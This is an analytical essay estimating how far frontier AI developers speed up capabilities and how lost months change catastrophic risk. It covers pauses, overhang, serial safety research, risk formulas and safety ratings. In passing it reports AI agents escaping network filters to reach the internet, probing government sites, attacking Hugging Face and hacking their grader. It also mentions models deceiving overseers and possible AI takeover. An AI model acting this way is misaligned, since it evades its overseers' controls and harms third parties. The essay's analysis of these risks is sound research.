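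Chips still matter. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, as well as for the final run. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may also be exceptions that used more computing power, according to a comment by Vladimir Nesov on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that Anthropic's newer methods could now produce a similar model with about a third of that.

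The disclosure could imply either a shorter or a longer delay. If a frontier model needs less computation than people thought, more companies could afford to build one, and any single company is easier to replace. But a rival that lacks the methods can't catch up on schedule just by buying more chips. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, although it has not seen their figures. If McCandlish is right, the delay from Anthropic's departure would depend more on how quickly its methods spread than on who gets its hardware.

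### Overhang

A pause can also delay capabilities by less time than it lasts. While a developer holds back a training run, factories keep producing chips and researchers keep finding better methods. These unused improvements, called an overhang, let capabilities jump when training resumes.

How much a developer can catch up after a pause depends on which work it paused. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a developer halted large training runs for six months but continued its research at that pace, its next run would get about 2.4 times (the square root of six) as much out of the same chips. It would probably have newer chips too. If these gains recovered four of the six months, the delay would be two months.

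A developer that slows down is unlikely to make up all the lost time later. Researchers learn from training each model what to change in the next one, and they increasingly use their latest model to do the research, so delaying a model slows the research too. If a developer closes completely, it leaves less of an overhang than an industry-wide pause would, because other companies start using its chips straight away.

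A pause that limits only pretraining, the first stage of training, may still let capabilities advance through later stages. OpenAI has proposed that developers hold to common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two of Anthropic's objections: companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, and they could use the time to find better training methods. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capabilities and o3 scored 149. At the pace of frontier progress since late 2024, a gain of that size would take more than a year and a half.

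### How far apart the developers are

That trend comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Easy tests can't distinguish between good models, and developers rarely run all the same ones. Ho and colleagues' method estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so models can be compared even if they weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

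Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Dividing a gap in points by 14 gives a rough gap in years. The table shows these gaps for the best models each group had released by the end of 2025, using Epoch AI's scores. The last row covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

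| Developer | Best model | Score | Range of uncertainty | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 149.0 to 157.0 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 146.6 to 152.6 | 3.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 144.6 to 150.0 | 5.6 |
| Alibaba (open weights) | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 145.3 | 142.0 to 147.8 | 7.5 |

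If Google DeepMind and Gemini 3 Pro had disappeared at that moment, the frontier would have moved back by less than two months, while losing Anthropic would not have moved it. The ranges for the top three developers overlap, so their order is uncertain.

The open-weight gap also depends on when one measures it. Alibaba released its model in July 2025, about three months after OpenAI's o3 first passed the same score. By December no open-weight model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Alibaba's, and the gap had grown to about eight months. The date an open-weight model reaches a capability may matter more for the risk of criminal misuse than the date any model first reaches it, because the developer of a downloadable model can't control what people do with it.

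A snapshot can also hide how much one company contributed to the trend. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI accounted for most of the frontier's acceleration in 2024. The rate at which Anthropic's models improved didn't increase until late 2025, when it roughly doubled and they caught up. Nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year apart. If so, the frontier might have kept improving at its slower rate for months without OpenAI, and for longer if Anthropic learned the approach from OpenAI's example.

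Some rivals were faster. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and it scores 135 on the index. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that scores 139. By then OpenAI had released the full o1, which scores 142, so DeepSeek had matched the preview but was still behind OpenAI.

By late 2026 Anthropic was ahead. It keeps its own version of the index, which, according to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, mixes internal and public tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on this version and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which probably favors Claude.

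The 3-point gap equals about two and a half months of progress at the old rate of 14 points a year. But Anthropic's models gained 7.5 points between June and September, a rate of 30 a year, which would cover 3 points in just over a month. Faster progress makes the same gap shorter in calendar time if the follower speeds up too, but otherwise the gap widens. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, so lags measured in 2025 may already be a poor guide.

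Released models don't show the whole gap either. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the index, almost seven points above Fable 5.2. OpenAI has an unreleased model from the same month, but Anthropic has no score for it. Nobody outside the two companies can tell which is ahead, or by how much.

These are gaps in general ability, not in the ability to cause a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, but those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts, showed no acceleration. A two-month gap on the index could therefore correspond to a much longer gap in a field such as laboratory biology.

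### The lead of Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest recent case of a developer jumping ahead is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, fits a straight line to the company's earlier frontier models, and the line rises by about 13.6 index points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line. At that rate, 5.8 points is 0.43 years of progress, or about five months.

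Other readings of the same data give somewhat different answers. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump, applies Anthropic's steepest estimate of the speed-up, 4.28 times the earlier rate, to the two months after Claude Opus 4.6. That gives 8.6 months of progress in two months, which put Anthropic about six and a half months ahead of its old schedule. If the speed-up began with Opus 4.5 instead, Anthropic's estimate falls to 1.86 times the earlier rate and the gain to just under four months. Five months is a reasonable middle figure.

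The five months measure Anthropic's jump ahead of its own trend, and its lead over rivals may have been smaller. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had been behind on the index and might simply have caught up. At the end of 2025 it trailed Google DeepMind by about three and a half months. If that was still true in April, the jump put Anthropic less than two months ahead of Google DeepMind.

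Todd also suggested that Anthropic might have used an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. If so, Anthropic had brought some of its own future progress forward, and a rival willing to spend as much might have done the same. However, Anthropic credits the gains it can identify to human research, and says the details are too sensitive to publish. If its lead rests on that research, rivals would find it harder to catch up by spending more.

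The next model, Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was only one point above the old line. Without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model that month would have scored almost five points lower, a difference of about four months. The world's frontier would have dropped only to the level of the best rival model.

OpenAI needed at most seven months to match Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored about 161, according to the essay's reading of Anthropic's chart, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November. The gap is large enough that OpenAI probably caught up well before then. So without Anthropic, the frontier that spring would probably have been between a few weeks and a few months behind. This range assumes that OpenAI would have worked at the same pace without Mythos to catch up with.

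### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's two pauses look like a natural experiment on how much time a pause buys. They are a poor one.

After the two-week halt in August, OpenAI resumed some of the work. 刘 reported that the company used smaller training runs and evaluations to test its safeguards while the largest run stayed on hold. Sam Altman, its chief executive, still expected to release new models soon and said the slowdown would affect later ones. Any delay would therefore show up months later, in a model whose original release date outsiders never knew.

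The September pause was broader. On 20 September an AI agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

Pauses of a week or two are too short to show up in the index, even if OpenAI lost two weeks to each one and recovered none of that time through overhang. Two weeks of progress is about half a point if the index rises 14 points a year, and just over one point if it rises 30. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.2 alone is eight points wide.

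Pretraining loss is a more precise measure, but it can't show whether the August halt delayed progress, because the halt affected reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and does not change the loss. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This finding therefore doesn't show that the pauses caused no delay.

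OpenAI's motives for pausing are uncertain too. Some commenters on Altman's announcement suspected that companies might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, and 刘 agreed that outsiders can hardly tell whether a pause is really about safety. If OpenAI would have stopped a disappointing run anyway, the pause did not delay new capabilities.

The August halt shows that a leading developer can stop important training for two weeks and then resume some of it. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again as further problems emerge. The new safeguards may slow research more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The monitoring continues after the pause ends, and it will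 slow research for as long as chips are scarce.

OpenAI could settle some of this by publishing when it had planned to finish the run it put on hold and when it actually finished. Anthropic has begun to release related figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company divides its computing power, which could show whether a pause moves chips away from building more capable models.

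Anthropic's delay will be a slightly better test. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment instead, 机器之心 reported. Six weeks of progress is about 1.6 to 3.5 index points. If Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is longer than six weeks, the frontier could be delayed by the full six weeks, minus any time Anthropic recovers by improving its methods in the meantime. If the lead is only a month, the frontier will be delayed by a month at most.

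## What earlier arrival costs in time for safety research

Anthropic's six-week delay lowers risk only if people use the six weeks to make AI safer. The acceleration effect therefore depends on both how many months a developer adds or removes and how much each month changes the risk. The second is harder to estimate, because some safety research goes faster with more people and some does not.

### Research that more people cannot speed up

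A company that wants to test a model on a thousand tasks can hire more testers and finish sooner. Hiring helps much less when each step of research depends on the results of the previous one. Serial time is the calendar time this kind of research needs.

In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares (2022) used this idea to argue against speeding up AI. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. He was answering researchers who say their work advances AI capabilities but advances alignment more.

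In his simplified example, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can split 900 of these into separate five-year projects. The other 100 belong to four projects that each take one researcher 25 years, and more researchers or money would not speed them up. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish everything. If a developer brings AGI forward by two years, the four long projects will not be finished in time, even if the developer completes all 900 person-years of the other work.

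Soares thinks that observing how current models behave is the easiest alignment work to divide up, and that working out the right concepts for understanding minds is the hardest to divide. He compares the latter to developing general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have done without years of rethinking the basics. He adds that a field sometimes has to train a new generation in flawed concepts before somebody finds better ones. If alignment needs three rounds of that, five years won't be enough, however many people join.

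One commenter objected that all his examples come from mathematics and theory, where work is unusually serial. Engineering goes much faster when more people work on it, as in wartime. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what the engineers should build. People who think current methods mostly need refining will value calendar time less than people who think the main idea is still missing.

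### Converting months into risk

Suppose each extra year of preparation cuts the risk of catastrophe by 17 percent, leaving 83 percent of it. Half a year then leaves the square root of 0.83, or about 91 percent. Losing half a year does the reverse: it divides the risk by 0.91, which is the same as multiplying it by 1.10. If each year cuts risk by a share *r* and the world loses *t* years, then

risk multiplier = 1 / (1 − r)^t

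The earlier invented example used this 1.10 to raise risk from 20 percent to 22. The 17 percent is invented too, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Each extra year cuts risk by | 1 month lost | 3 months lost | 6 months lost | 12 months lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 17% | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 1.06 | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

A constant rate fits a world where the crucial research is equally likely to succeed in any year, however long people have worked on it. The rate is far from constant in Soares's example, where the research can still succeed if it loses one of its 26 years, but not if it loses two.

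Real research probably lies somewhere between. If the work takes three steps that must follow one another, each lasting a year on average, the chance that it is still unfinished is 92 percent after one year, 68 percent after two, 42 percent after three, 24 percent after four and 12 percent after five. That chance falls by only 8 percentage points in the first year, by about 25 in each of the second and third, and by 11 in the fifth.

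It follows, oddly, that someone who thinks alignment is extremely hard should expect one extra month to achieve very little on its own. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is close to this position. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even if AI systems help with the research. On that view, it hardly matters if one developer changes the time available by a few months, while an international agreement that gave researchers ten more years could matter enormously.

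A commenter on Soares's essay proposed the opposite pattern, in which the first months count most. The commenter guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding roughly how to build AGI and reaching strong superintelligence is worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the future. By that guess, cutting the period from a year to six months would lose 0.5 to 1 percentage points, compared with 2 points in the invented example. Cutting it from ten years to nine and a half would lose less than a tenth as much as cutting it from a year to six months.

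### Are early months worth as much as late ones?

A speed-up removes research time from the stage of AI development at which it happens. A developer that brought the models of 2023 forward by six months shortened the period when researchers had only weaker models to study. If later progress took as long as it would have anyway, researchers had just as much time with stronger models. The timing matters because alignment research depends partly on which models are available to study. If it needed only thought, a month lost in 2018 would matter as much as a month lost in 2026, since both would bring the deadline forward equally.

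Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI until 2021, argued in 2023 that losing time early on does little harm. He was defending his research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the model for answers like the ones they prefer. Critics said that RLHF made AI more useful and so hastened dangerous AI. Christiano replied that most of the effective safety work will happen when researchers have systems close to being dangerous, because only those will show realistic forms of problems such as deception. He guessed that his work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought that losing even a week would have mattered little, because so little of what happened in a week of 2018 reduced the risk. He also expected an overhang to cancel most of the benefit of going slower.

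Christiano's research gives some support to each side. He and his colleagues developed RLHF on models far weaker than today's, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, so early work could produce a lasting method. But he had expected more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3. By his own account, he was off by about a factor of 100 in model size, so extra years before GPT-3 would have done little to advance those methods.

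In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument about pauses in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says that calls to slow down in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment.

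Amodei gives no figure. If "greatly" means halving the risk, and this takes two years, each year cuts risk by 29 percent, and losing six months now multiplies the risk by 1.19. If halving it takes one year, the multiplier is 1.41. For six months lost before 2023, his argument implies a multiplier close to 1. This is convenient for Anthropic, since most of the speeding up it may have done in its first years would then have added little risk. It is much less convenient for a company that is now in the lead, because any speeding up it does now would add more.

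Some useful safety work did not need advanced models, including some of Amodei's own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls working on AI's risks as early as 2016, the year he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper described reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Ten years later, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hack the grader judging their performance. Researchers had identified an important problem a decade early but still had not solved it, perhaps because the solution needed better models, or because too few people worked on it.

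Soares replies that the late period will be too short. Once AI is nearly dangerous, he expects several teams to make the same discoveries, thieves to steal what the teams don't publish, and excited people to persuade themselves that it is fine to go on. He expects more researchers to join at that point, but too late to finish the serial part of the work. Recent forecasts make this worry look reasonable. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. That fits Christiano's view that the late months are the valuable ones, but it means few of them may be left.

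A developer that plans to slow down at the end also needs to be ahead of its competitors at that point. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to be less than a month ahead when it reaches the most capable AI it thinks it can control.

Governments need time as well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, because they move so slowly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies including Amodei, says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately. People could have started on some of those tools in 2023, because checking how a company uses its chips doesn't require a model that can hack. It's unclear whether governments would have used an extra year. If they act only when a model alarms them, they would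 also pass laws earlier when such models arrive earlier.

### AI systems that do safety research

AI now does some alignment research, so each calendar month could yield more safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes automated researchers built from Claude Opus 4.8. Each one had to fix a known fault in another model, such as deception, flattery or giving in to attempts to get round its safeguards. The automated researcher read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the test results to improve the method. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced human researchers up to eight hours to devise methods for the same tests.

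The best automated methods beat the human ones. They also worked on a test the automated researchers had not trained against, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from did not improve their results. For this kind of work, a developer with enough chips can now use them in place of a good deal of human time.

But Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already measure. They left out problems that have no reliable test, such as finding information a model has but does not report. On those problems, an automated researcher could make mistakes or deliberately mislead people without anyone noticing.

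Some theoretical work has become faster too. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 478* how Resolution, an AI safety startup, had AI agents turn the proof of a deep theorem in geometry into a form that a computer can check. The company hopes the result will help explain how a model's training affects its behavior in new situations. A researcher and some agents wrote a 112-page plan, which other agents carried out. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced some 600,000 lines of code. Long chains of steps that depend on one another, like this one, used to take years. But the plan closely followed the existing literature, so the agents did not have to decide which theorem mattered, and Soares expects questions like that to take up most of the lost time.

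AI also speeds up the research that makes models more capable. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace. METR would not be surprised if the new pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

If capability research doubles in speed, two years of progress takes one. If safety research does not speed up, the world loses a year of preparation. When each year of preparation cuts risk by 17 percent, that loss multiplies risk by 1.20. If safety research also doubles in speed, the total amount of preparation is unchanged, but six months now holds what used to be a year's worth, so losing six months multiplies risk by 1.20 instead of 1.10. In both cases, Congress and the courts have half as long to respond.

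Safety research may well fall behind capability research. In *AI Takeoff* (2026), by ronbodkin, AI gets better at research with measurable results six times as fast as it gets better at judging whether those measurements reflect anything of real value. The model covers AI research in general, so the slow improvement in judgment holds back capabilities too. The forecast date for AI that can do nearly all expert work is February 2029, or June 2027 if judgment improves as fast as the rest. If alignment research depends on judgment more than capability research does, the gap between the two widens.

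A developer can give safety research a head start. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capability research during the first 14 days after training, which leaves the model free for safety work. Lifland projects that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. If each year of delay cuts risk by 17 percent, four weeks would cut a 20 percent risk to 19.7 percent. He puts the gain from the six-week pretraining delay at two or three days, though he suspects that is slightly too low. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The 14 days would be worth more than this estimate if the newest model is much better at alignment research than the one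 before it.

### When going faster lowers the risk

Some economists argue that losing time can make the world safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes state risk, which comes from being at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing something new. A world where many people can engineer a deadly virus and nobody can stop it faces state risk as long as that remains true. A laboratory experiment that might go wrong poses a transition risk.

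Take state risk first. Suppose the danger per year is *h* over some stretch of technology of length *L*, and technology advances at speed *v*. Crossing the stretch takes L / v years, so

risk from the stretch = h × L / v

If the danger in all the stretches adds up to a total, *X*, the chance of surviving them all is e^(−X). If the world spends ten years at a danger of 2 percent a year, *X* is 0.20 and the chance of survival is 82 percent. At twice the speed, the world spends only five years at that danger, which halves *X* to 0.10 and raises the chance of survival to 90 percent.

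This works only if the danger falls toward zero over time. If it never does, catastrophe will eventually happen with or without a temporary speedup. Stopping development forever at a dangerous level would also end in catastrophe.

With transition risk, the danger per year depends on the speed itself. Let it be c × v^z, where *c* measures how dangerous this stretch of technology is to develop and *z* how strongly speed matters. The crossing still takes L / v years, so

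risk from the stretch = c × v^z × L / v = c × L × v^(z − 1)

If *z* is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk. Each new technology is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, equally dangerous whether the pulls come a day or a year apart. If *z* is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the danger per year but halves the time, so the total risk doubles. If *z* is below 1, going faster lowers the total risk. A complete stop removes all transition risk, because nobody develops the later technologies.

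Amodei thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI. He rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with fixed odds, which is the case where *z* equals 1. If faster progress leaves less time to test each model, *z* is above 1. Under the 17 percent figure, risk would rise by a factor of 1.10 if a step that now takes a year took six months. Solving 2^(z − 1) = 1.10 gives a modest *z* of about 1.14.

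Slower AI progress would also prolong any danger that better AI could end. In one of their simulations, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, waiting six more months adds 0.05 percentage points of risk, while losing six months of preparation adds 2 points in the invented example. The risk from waiting would have to be about 4 percent a year to cancel the benefit of the extra preparation.

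The economists' result for state risk also assumes that everything affecting the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. Danger per year equals the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where *t* is the number of years from now. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the total danger *X* is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, *X* is infinite and survival is impossible. An AI developer creates much the same situation when it speeds up AI but not the serial part of alignment research or the passing of laws.

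Trammell and Aschenbrenner's other argument is that growth makes people richer, and richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. Under standard assumptions about how people value extra consumption, going faster can lower transition risk even when *z* is 2, provided governments respond in the best possible way and have already started to limit the danger. This result depends partly on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing sewage for new viruses. The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high".

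This argument fits the AI race poorly. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the model, points out that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if AI systems' values become fixed before people recognise the danger, the extra safety spending may never come. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

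### Estimating the value of a month

A survey could ask experts for the risk of catastrophe if a given capability arrives in 2028, and again if it arrives in 2029 with everything else unchanged. An expert who answers 20 percent and then 16.6 percent thinks the extra year cuts the risk by 17 percent. The survey should also ask about a five-year delay, because Lifland and Amodei might give similar answers for one year and very different answers for five. It should specify at what stage of AI development the extra time comes, because a year with 2023's models differs from a year with today's.

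A second method would be to list when people first described each past safety problem and when they first had a solution they could rely on. Suppose 20 problems had been open for a combined 100 years, and people had solved 15 of them. That is 0.15 solutions per problem per year, or about a 14 percent chance of solving a given problem in any year. The list must include the unsolved problems, because leaving them out makes the chance look too high. If those five account for 40 of the 100 years, the apparent chance rises to 22 percent without them. Researchers' own plans would be a poor substitute for this record. Christiano says that two of his schedules for RLHF work on language models were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

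Solving a given percentage of the problems on the list doesn't lower catastrophic risk by the same percentage, though. One unsolved problem may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the worst problem may not be on the list.

Researchers could use the backlog of known unsolved problems to estimate how much of the remaining work is serial. For each problem, they would say which others must be solved first and how long it would take with unlimited staff and chips. The whole program can't finish sooner than its longest chain of dependent problems. If that chain takes three years and dangerous systems are one year away, no amount of hiring will close the gap. Automated researchers might soon fix many of the faults that Chen and colleagues tested, but still not shorten the chain at all.

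Anthropic could measure part of this directly during its six-week delay. It could publish a list of the alignment and security problems it plans to work on, with the date it would have expected to solve each one without the delay, and report afterwards which ones it solved early.

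## How safe a developer is compared with whoever would replace it

A developer that makes dangerous capabilities arrive sooner can still lower total risk if it is much more careful than the company that would take its place. But its care directly reduces only the risk from its own systems. It can prevent a catastrophe that starts at a competitor only by changing what the competitor does, and that effect belongs under rivals' response.

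### From relative safety to total risk

Call an AI system decisive if its safety settles whether a catastrophe happens, as might be true of the first system able to take control away from people. A developer's hazard is the chance of catastrophe if the decisive system is its own. Let *q* be the chance that the developer builds the decisive system, and let *r* be its hazard divided by its replacement's. With a chance of 1 − q, somebody else builds the decisive system and the developer's care makes no difference, so

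risk multiplier = (1 − q) + q × r = 1 − q(1 − r)

If *q* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.5, the multiplier is 0.85, the same figure used for the safety margin in the earlier invented example. With these values, a developer half as hazardous as its replacement cuts total risk by only 15 percent.

| Chance of building the decisive system (q) | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
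| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

Suppose the developer also brings capabilities forward by six months. If each year of preparation cuts risk by 17 percent, losing those six months multiplies risk by 1.10. To offset that increase, the developer must be about 30 percent less hazardous than its replacement if *q* is 0.3, or about 15 percent less hazardous if *q* is 0.6.

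This gives a careful company a reason to try to win the race. If *r* is 0.5, doubling *q* from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the multiplier from 0.85 to 0.70, which more than offsets the factor of 1.05 from losing three months. If *r* is 0.9, the same doubling lowers the multiplier only from 0.97 to 0.94, and the three lost months more than cancel the gain. A company that overestimates how careful it is will therefore race in cases where racing increases the risk.

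The formula assumes that the other companies in the race are about as hazardous as the replacement. If they are twice as hazardous as the replacement, the developer can affect a smaller share of the total risk, and 0.85 becomes 0.91.

This comparison also fits loss of control better than misuse. A criminal who wants help with a weapon will pick the least protected model that is good enough, so one company's strong safeguards help only until a poorly protected model catches up. At the end of 2025 the best open-weight model was about eight months behind the frontier, so the leader's safeguards could delay such a criminal by about eight months at most.

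### Choosing the replacement

Suppose a developer's hazard is 12 percent, and its three rivals, from the most capable to the least, have hazards of 10, 16 and 30 percent. These numbers are invented too. The change in total risk is *q* times the difference between the developer's hazard and its replacement's. With *q* at 0.3:

| Who takes the developer's place | Replacement's hazard | r | Change in total risk |
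|---|---|---|---|
| The next in line | 10% | 1.20 | +0.6 points |
| A mix of 60%, 30% and 10% of the three rivals | 13.8% | 0.87 | −0.5 points |
| A plain average of the three | 18.7% | 0.64 | −2.0 points |

The developer raises risk compared with the first replacement and lowers it compared with the other two, though nothing about the developer has changed.

How much weight each rival should get depends on the kind of harm. For a decisive system, an analyst should weight each rival by how much its chance of building that system would rise if the developer left. For fraud and other harms that grow with use, an analyst should weight each rival by the share of the developer's customers it would gain. A plain average across rivals is hard to defend in either case, because it gives a company far behind the frontier as much weight as the runner-up.

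The mix also depends on whether the developer closes or pauses, because rivals would hire far more of its staff if it closed. A safety team that moved from Anthropic to OpenAI might make OpenAI more careful than it is today, but the extra customers and chips might also lead it to rush.

In late 2026, the companies nearest the frontier besides Anthropic are OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so one of them would probably take Anthropic's place. xAI and DeepSeek are months behind, and either would have to overtake OpenAI and Google DeepMind to reach the decisive system first.

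### What safety ratings measure

The broadest public comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert graded only the domains they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. An A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

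| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | D |
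| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic scores 0.38 points above OpenAI and 1.56 points above the average of the other eight developers. Its lead is therefore about four times as large if its replacement would be like the average of those eight rather than like OpenAI.

The overall score is a poor measure of catastrophic risk because it also counts watermarks, user privacy and military contracts. The most relevant domain is existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ in that domain. The reviewers rated OpenAI slightly higher on risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and used outside testers. Anthropic's overall lead comes mostly from governance, openness, its written framework and the "current harms" domain.

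The choice of some openness indicators is also subjective. One is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, which four of the nine did not. Another is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

Grades can change a lot between editions. DeepSeek scored 1.02 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 0.47 in the edition about seven months later. That drop is larger than the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores. DeepSeek may have become less careful relative to what its models can do, but the institute had also added two indicators and a new reviewer.

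SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, rates only companies' safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51 percent. No company scored 25 percent or more for defining how much risk it would accept.

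Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies had made written commitments, without judging how good those commitments were, and they note that practice may differ. Their scores date from before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar pledges, so the four highest-scoring companies now differ less on pausing, the precaution that would matter most in an emergency.

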